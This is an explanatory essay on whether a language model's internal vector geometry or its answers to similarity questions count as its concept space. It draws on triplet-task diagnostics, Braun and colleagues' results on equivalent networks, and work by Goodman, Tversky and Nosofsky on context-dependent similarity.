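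2. **Ask every triplet in both orders.** Linhardt and colleagues found that reversing the options made a large difference only for the smaller Qwen models, so position bias is likely here. (They had good reason to randomise the order, because the human choice came first in 70% of the original triplets.) But with a random order, position bias only pulls a score towards 50%. If 80% of the usable answers depended on position, the other 20% would have to match people just 30% of the time to give 46%. With about 2,400 usable answers, 46% is also some four standard errors below 50%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The researcher should average each option's log-probability over the two orders and score the result. If it comes close to 80%, position bias was hiding a human-like preference.

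3. **Replace the anchor.** Asking about the same two options with many unrelated anchors shows which word the model prefers regardless of the anchor. The researcher can subtract that preference from the score with the real anchor. If the answers then match people much better, the model was favouring particular words. If the real anchor still pushes the model away from the human choice, the model is using the anchor in the wrong direction, as Qwen2.5-VL-7B did with "in front or behind".

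4. **Change the question.** The researcher can name the relation, add a few worked examples, or ask which word is less close to the anchor. A model that gives the same word for "closer" and "less close" isn't responding to the difference between the questions. If naming the relation brings the answers and vectors together, the original question was ambiguous.

5. **Read the vectors inside the prompt.** The 80% comes from words presented one at a time, without a question. The researcher should compute the cosine similarities again from the words' hidden states in the full prompt. If these no longer match people, the prompt has changed the structure. If they still do, the next step is to train a probe at the position where the model answers and test it on new words. A probe that stays near 50% at every layer suggests that the model never makes the comparison, or that the result doesn't reach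 the answer. A probe that does well in the middle layers and worse near the end suggests that later layers override it. If it does well all the way through, the output probably isn't using the result.

6. **Swap activations between prompts.** Take the options "rat" and "piano" with the anchors "mouse" and "violin". The researcher runs both prompts, inserts the hidden states for "violin" into the "mouse" prompt at one layer, and checks whether "piano" becomes more likely. Swapping in another rodent provides a control. If "violin" has a much larger effect in the expected direction, the model's answers do depend on those states. If it has no effect at any layer, even when the researcher swaps several layers together, the answers probably don't depend on the structure behind the 80%.

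In the larger Qwen-2.5 models, the answers did as well as the vectors, even though the vectors were no better than the small model's. The small model therefore probably has trouble following the question or comparing the words, and steps 3 to 5 are the most likely to show which.

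## Which reading counts as a model's concept space

Finding that the small Qwen model loses the result of the comparison before it answers would explain why its vectors and answers disagree. It wouldn't settle whether "rat" or "meow" is closer to "cat" in the model's concept space, because a concept space is supposed to be the one structure behind every task, and the vectors and answers give two different structures.

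A researcher could treat the model's internal geometry, its answers, or whatever many tasks have in common as the concept space. Some philosophers and psychologists would reply that no single space exists, because things are similar only in some respect.

### The geometry inside the model

The case for internal geometry is that it exists before anyone asks the model a question. Training fixes the weights that produce the vector for "cat", while an answer also depends on the wording, the order of the options and the temperature. If the same weights give different answers to two versions of a question, the vectors seem to be better evidence of the model's concepts than either answer.

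Ramidi and Scharp come close to this view. They argue that a vector carries meaning only through its relations to other vectors. If developers train a model twice from different random starting points, the vector for "cat" may point in two unrelated directions, but its relations to the vectors for "kitten" and "truck" should be much the same.

They also describe evidence that these relations are far from arbitrary. One study matched images with words by comparing the relations among the images with the relations among the words, without any image–word pairs to learn from. Its accuracy reached 100% in a small test with ten classes. A version designed for larger problems correctly classified 51.1% of the images in a standard ten-class collection, compared with 10% for guessing. Because all the training data come from human life on Earth, Ramidi and Scharp don't conclude that the shared geometry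 is the structure of reality itself.

### One function, many geometries

A network's geometry can change completely without any change in what the network does. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly when this can happen in a simple kind of network. A two-layer linear network turns an input x into a hidden vector h and then into an output y:

h = W₁x and y = W₂h

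W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden vectors but leaves every output the same, because Q⁻¹ undoes Q.

We can show this by adding two networks to the earlier example, which has one coordinate for being an animal and one for having to do with cats. The inputs are (1, 1) for the cat, (1, 0) for the rat and (0, 1) for the meow. Network A doubles the first coordinate in its hidden layer and halves it at the output. Network B does the same with the second coordinate.

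| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden vector for "cat" | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Hidden vector for "rat" | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Hidden vector for "meow" | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Cosine similarity, cat–rat | .89 | .45 |
| Cosine similarity, cat–meow | .45 | .89 |
| Output for "cat" | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Networks A and B give identical outputs for every possible input, but internally, "cat" is closest to "rat" in Network A and to "meow" in Network B. If people chose "meow" as the closest match, a comparison based on internal representations would score Network A as wrong and Network B as right.

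Braun and colleagues show that a network can solve the same task with very different hidden geometries. For a task that required placing items in a hierarchy, they found weights that solved it perfectly while the items' hidden vectors traced the shape of an elephant. They also let networks drift randomly among sets of weights that compute the same function, and the RSA correlations between these networks fluctuated unpredictably. Networks with the same hidden geometry can also compute different functions, because changing only the later weights changes the function but not the geometry.

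They then asked what would tie the geometry to the task. Good performance on new data doesn't, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs. Robustness to small random errors in the weights does. With suitably scaled noise, the expected extra error grows with

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where X holds all the inputs, so ‖W₁X‖² is the total squared length of the hidden vectors. For the three items above, this sum is 11.25 in both networks. The lowest value that any network computing the same function can reach is about 5.46, and every network that reaches it has a cosine of .60 for both cat–rat and cat–meow. The requirement leaves only one similarity matrix.

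The matrix still depends on which constraint the network meets. Minimising the size of the weights instead of the sum above also leaves only one possible matrix, but usually a different one. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore get an imperfect RSA score if each meets a different constraint.

The proofs cover only two-layer linear networks, which are far simpler than a language model. But Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits. They reshaped its hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing its answer for any training image. A simpler way to alter the geometry is to add hidden units whose outgoing weights are all zero. These units affect every cosine similarity without changing any output.

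The geometry of real language models need not be arbitrary. Training often favours small weights, and different models' vectors resemble one another far more than they would if each model's geometry were random. Still, the result means that researchers need further evidence about how training constrained a model before they can infer its geometry from its behaviour, or its behaviour from its geometry. It also makes plain cosine similarity hard to defend as the measure of a model's concepts, because it ignores how much influence the later weights give each coordinate.

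### Concepts as guides to behaviour

People have concepts partly so that they can act on them. Someone with the concept of a poisonous mushroom avoids eating certain mushrooms. If a person ate mushrooms indiscriminately, it would be odd to say they had the concept, even if their brain activity for mushrooms followed an orderly pattern. On this view, the structure in a model's answers is its concept space. Networks A and B have the same concepts because they do the same things, and their hidden layers differ only in how they do them.

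Ku and colleagues offer a framework that fits this view, although they don't defend the view itself. They borrow three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr: the problem a system solves, the representations and procedures it uses, and the physical means of carrying them out. They place similarity judgments at the middle level, as evidence about representations, and the geometry of activations at the lowest. Under this framework, psychologists could then infer a model's concepts from its behaviour, as they usually do with people.

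Some of a model's answers plainly don't reflect its concepts. If a model always picks the first option, swapping the options changes its answer but not its concept of a cat. Ku and colleagues apply the distinction between competence and performance to such cases, since a poor answer may come from the phrasing of the question rather than a missing ability. But a researcher who uses this distinction has to decide which answers to discount. The obvious rule is to discount whatever depends on one particular way of asking, which favors what several tasks share over the answers to any single task.

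### What several tasks have in common

Psychologists often assume that many kinds of behaviour reflect the same similarities. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, list several behaviours besides similarity ratings. People confuse similar items, take longer to say they are different, falsely remember having seen one when they saw the other, and put them in the same category. Each measure has its own distortions, so agreement among them is better evidence of an underlying structure than any single measure.

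Suresh and colleagues took this approach when they judged GPT-3's concepts by whether three tasks gave the same structure. It has an advantage over the first two views because position bias in triplets and trouble using a numerical scale are unlikely to distort a model's answers in the same way.

However, tasks can share very little structure. Almost any task will separate reptiles from tools, so a researcher could find a stable concept space that contains little beyond that distinction. A space built by averaging several tasks is also stable across those tasks by construction. A fairer test would build the space from, say, features and triplets, then use it to predict the model's behaviour on a third task.

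### Similarity in some respect

The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought the whole search was confused. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), he called similarity "a pretender, an imposter, a quack". He argued that saying two things are similar conveys almost nothing unless we specify in what respect. For example, when judging which bags at an airport are most alike, a spectator might compare their shape and colour, a pilot their weight, and a passenger their destination or owner.

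We can't measure similarity by counting shared properties if any class of things counts as a property. In a world with only a cat, a rat and a meow, the cat and the rat both belong to two classes, {cat, rat} and {cat, rat, meow}. The cat and the meow also share two, {cat, meow} and {cat, rat, meow}. With n things, every pair shares exactly 2ⁿ⁻² classes. The cat can therefore be more similar to the rat than to the meow only if some properties count for more than others, and on Goodman's view similarity depends entirely on which properties we choose.

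Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, found that judged similarity can depend on the direction of the comparison. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Other students, who rated 21 pairs of countries, gave higher similarity ratings on average when the less prominent country came first. A distance can't reproduce this asymmetry, because the distance from A to B always equals the distance from B to A.

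Tversky proposed the contrast model instead, in which each object is a set of features:

S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

A ∩ B is the set of features that a and b share, A − B the set that only a has, and B − A the set that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. Suppose people know of two features that North Korea and China share, one that only North Korea has and four that only China has, and each counts as 1. With θ = 3, α = 1 and β = .5, North Korea's similarity to China is 6 − 1 − 2 = 3, while China's similarity to North Korea is 6 − 4 − .5 = 1.5. The two values differ because people give more weight to the features of the country they are asked about.

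The wording of a question can also change which features people consider. When one group was asked which of two pairs of countries was more similar, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. When another group was asked which pair was more *different*, 70% also chose the Germanys. Tversky proposed that people attend more to shared features when judging similarity and to distinctive ones when judging difference, and that they knew many of both for the Germanys. An odd-one-out question and a "which is closer" question might therefore bring out different features of the same items.

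Tversky's best-known result concerns the other options. People had to say which of three countries was most similar to Austria:

| Third option | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary | Chose the third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Replacing Poland with Norway reversed the order of Sweden and Hungary. Tversky argued that Poland made people think of political systems, where Austria resembled Sweden, while Norway made them think of geography. But the similarities may hardly have changed. Because Norway resembles Sweden, some people who would have chosen Sweden may have chosen Norway instead, and Poland may have drawn choices from Hungary in the same way. If each pair of neighbours is counted together, the Nordic share fell only from 49% to 40%, which could easily be chance in groups of 35.

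The replication evidence is another reason for caution. Tversky found an average shift of 9 percentage points across 20 such sets. According to FORRT's *Features of similarity*, a record of attempts to replicate the paper, Evers and Lakens (2014) found a shift of 4.75% but also reported no significant remaining effect (0.41%). The record lists the outcome as mixed. The asymmetries and the Germany result don't depend on this effect.

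Medin and colleagues found a more basic dependence, in which the comparison changes what people see. They drew figures with two possible readings, such as a comb-like shape whose last bump could be a fourth prong or part of the base. Each of 24 students saw this figure beside either a clear three-pronged shape or a clear four-pronged one, and listed what the two had in common and how they differed. Across 17 such figures, an average of 15.75 descriptions fitted the reading suggested by the neighbouring shape and 4.86 fitted the other. The bias held even when students listed differences. The comb-like figure therefore had no fixed number of prongs that a similarity space could represent.

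Yet Medin and colleagues reject Goodman's conclusion. The respects vary, but in systematic ways that psychologists can study, because comparing two things helps to select the respects. They also point out that similarity in many unspecified respects is useful in a way that similarity in one named respect isn't. It is sensible to keep away from an unfamiliar snake that is like a rattlesnake overall, but a likeness in colour alone is little evidence about its bite.

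### A fixed space with changing weights

Similarities that change systematically might still come from one fixed space. In Nosofsky's *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, people tried to identify each of 16 stimuli. Nosofsky used their confusions to place the stimuli in a space by multidimensional scaling, then predicted how people would sort the same stimuli in four category tasks. With the positions fixed, the predictions were accurate as long as the weights on the dimensions could change from task to task.

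In a simple version of this idea, the distance between items i and j is

dᵢⱼ = Σ wₘ |xᵢₘ − xⱼₘ|, summed over the dimensions m

where xᵢₘ is item i's position on dimension m and wₘ is the attention that the task gives to that dimension. Take an orange, a blueberry and a baseball, with the first coordinate for kind and the second for size:

| | Position | Distance from orange, weights .8 and .2 | Distance from orange, weights .2 and .8 |
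|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | (0, 7) | 0 | 0 |
| Blueberry | (0, 1) | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Baseball | (6, 7) | 4.8 | 1.2 |

The nearest neighbour changes from the blueberry to the baseball although no item has moved. Nosofsky and Johansen describe similarity as context-dependent in this sense, because it changes with attention and with how sharply similarity falls with distance. They concede much of what Goodman and Tversky said but keep a stable structure that a researcher can measure once and reuse. Explaining asymmetry still requires something extra, such as a separate measure of each item's prominence, because changing the weights can't make a distance depend on its direction.

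The weights must also be few. If 128 concepts have linearly independent vectors in a 4,096-dimensional model, some full matrix of weights will reproduce *any* possible set of cosine similarities among them, so a fixed space with such unrestricted weights would be compatible with every result. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* uses a readout that changes with a context image, and acknowledges that this method can reweight arbitrary directions, while human attention is limited to certain dimensions. The method's gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model and people share a set of dimensions.

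Timothy Rogers and others have a theory of how brains might combine a stable structure with flexible use. *Controlled semantic cognition relies upon dynamic and flexible interactions* proposes two systems. The first represents what people know about things, and has a hub in the anterior temporal lobe, towards the front of each side of the brain, connected to regions that deal with vision, sound and so on. The second is a control system, mainly in the prefrontal cortex, that adjusts the first to suit the task. When a person moves a piano, the control system might favour its weight over its sound, while the hub's representation of a piano stays the same. This stable representation is the "core" that Suresh and colleagues had in mind.

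Rogers and colleagues have also simulated the theory with neural networks that had to form context-independent concepts while still producing behaviour that suited the context. The networks did both best when they had a single deep hub and the control signals acted on the outer layers. This suggests that the arrangement works well, but it doesn't show that a transformer learns it. Other researchers treat knowledge and control as two aspects of one mechanism. If they are right, there may be no separate core to find.

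A researcher could test for a core in a language model with open weights by telling it to judge round objects by kind or by size, then computing a similarity matrix at every layer under each instruction. A core would be a layer where the two matrices are nearly the same and where altering an object's vector changes both kinds of judgment. The instruction has to come before the objects' names because later text can't affect their vectors in a left-to-right model.

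### Three tests for a concept space

A structure that deserves the name should predict behaviour that the researcher didn't use to build it. Altering it should change what the model does, and it should stay much the same across tasks. The views do well on different tests:

| View | Predicts new behaviour | Changes behaviour when altered | Stable across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal geometry | Modestly, with plain cosine similarity | Sometimes, and researchers can test it directly | Varies with layer and prompt |
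| Answers | Probably well on similar tasks | No direct test | Poor for GPT-3's ratings, unclear for newer models |
| Structure shared by tasks | Only a left-out task can show this | Only if researchers find it in the activations | Yes, for the tasks used to build it |
| No single space | Only once someone names the respect | Naming another respect should change the judgment | Not expected |

Nosofsky's study sets the standard for prediction because one set of positions accounted for four new tasks. The space built from GPT-4o's ratings of rocks did something similar, but it predicted how people sorted the rocks. We would need to know whether it also predicts how GPT-4o sorts them to judge whether it is GPT-4o's own concept space.

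The internal geometry has a clear advantage for alteration, because a researcher can edit a vector but not an answer. Intervention tests also address the gap that Braun and colleagues exposed, because an edit tests the geometry together with how later layers use it, which a similarity matrix leaves out. Halving the first hidden coordinate in Network A, without changing the later weights, changes the output for "cat" from (1, 1) to (.5, 1). Deleting hidden units with no outgoing weights doesn't change the output.

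Stability is the weakest test when used alone. A model that rates every pair 4 has perfectly stable similarities, and so does one that only distinguishes living things from tools. Requiring the same *similarities* on every task is also too strict, since people don't meet that standard when the respect in which they compare things changes. It makes more sense to require stable positions and allow a few weights to vary.

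By these tests, the best candidate for a concept space is a fixed set of positions with limited, task-dependent weights. It meets Goodman's objection because it lets similarity vary with the task. Experiments can also refute it, which they couldn't do if the weights were unlimited. We don't yet know whether a language model has such a space, because researchers have mostly run the three tests on different models with different items. If a model's answers need a new set of positions for each task, the no-single-space view is right about that model.

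### Choosing a reading for a purpose

A researcher who wants to predict a model's answers should start by collecting answers on a task close to the one of interest. For example, a shopping assistant may need to suggest replacements for products that are out of stock. It might group coffee with mugs when asked which products are "similar", but would probably choose tea when asked what could replace coffee. Vectors can help if the researcher fits the weights to the model's choices and tests them on new products.

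To explain how a model computes an answer, a researcher needs an internal reading taken on the prompt that produced the answer. A similarity matrix is not enough on its own, because Networks A and B have different matrices but compute the same thing. The researcher also has to change the vectors to find out which differences between them affect the output. For this purpose, a geometry that affects the answers explains more than one the model never uses, even if the unused one is closer to people's.

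The requirements are strictest when the model is used as a theory of human concepts. Nearly all human similarity data are answers, so the like-for-like comparison is with the model's answers to the same questions. Activation vectors are more comparable to brain recordings, but neither a match nor a mismatch between them shows whether the brain and the model compute the same function. The most convincing study would apply Nosofsky's design to both people and the model, fitting positions to one task, holding them fixed, and predicting several other tasks with a few weights. If the same positions worked for both, and the weights shifted in the same direction when the task changed, the model would be a serious candidate for a theory of how people organise those concepts. If only the predicted choices matched, the model would still be a useful substitute for collecting more human judgments.
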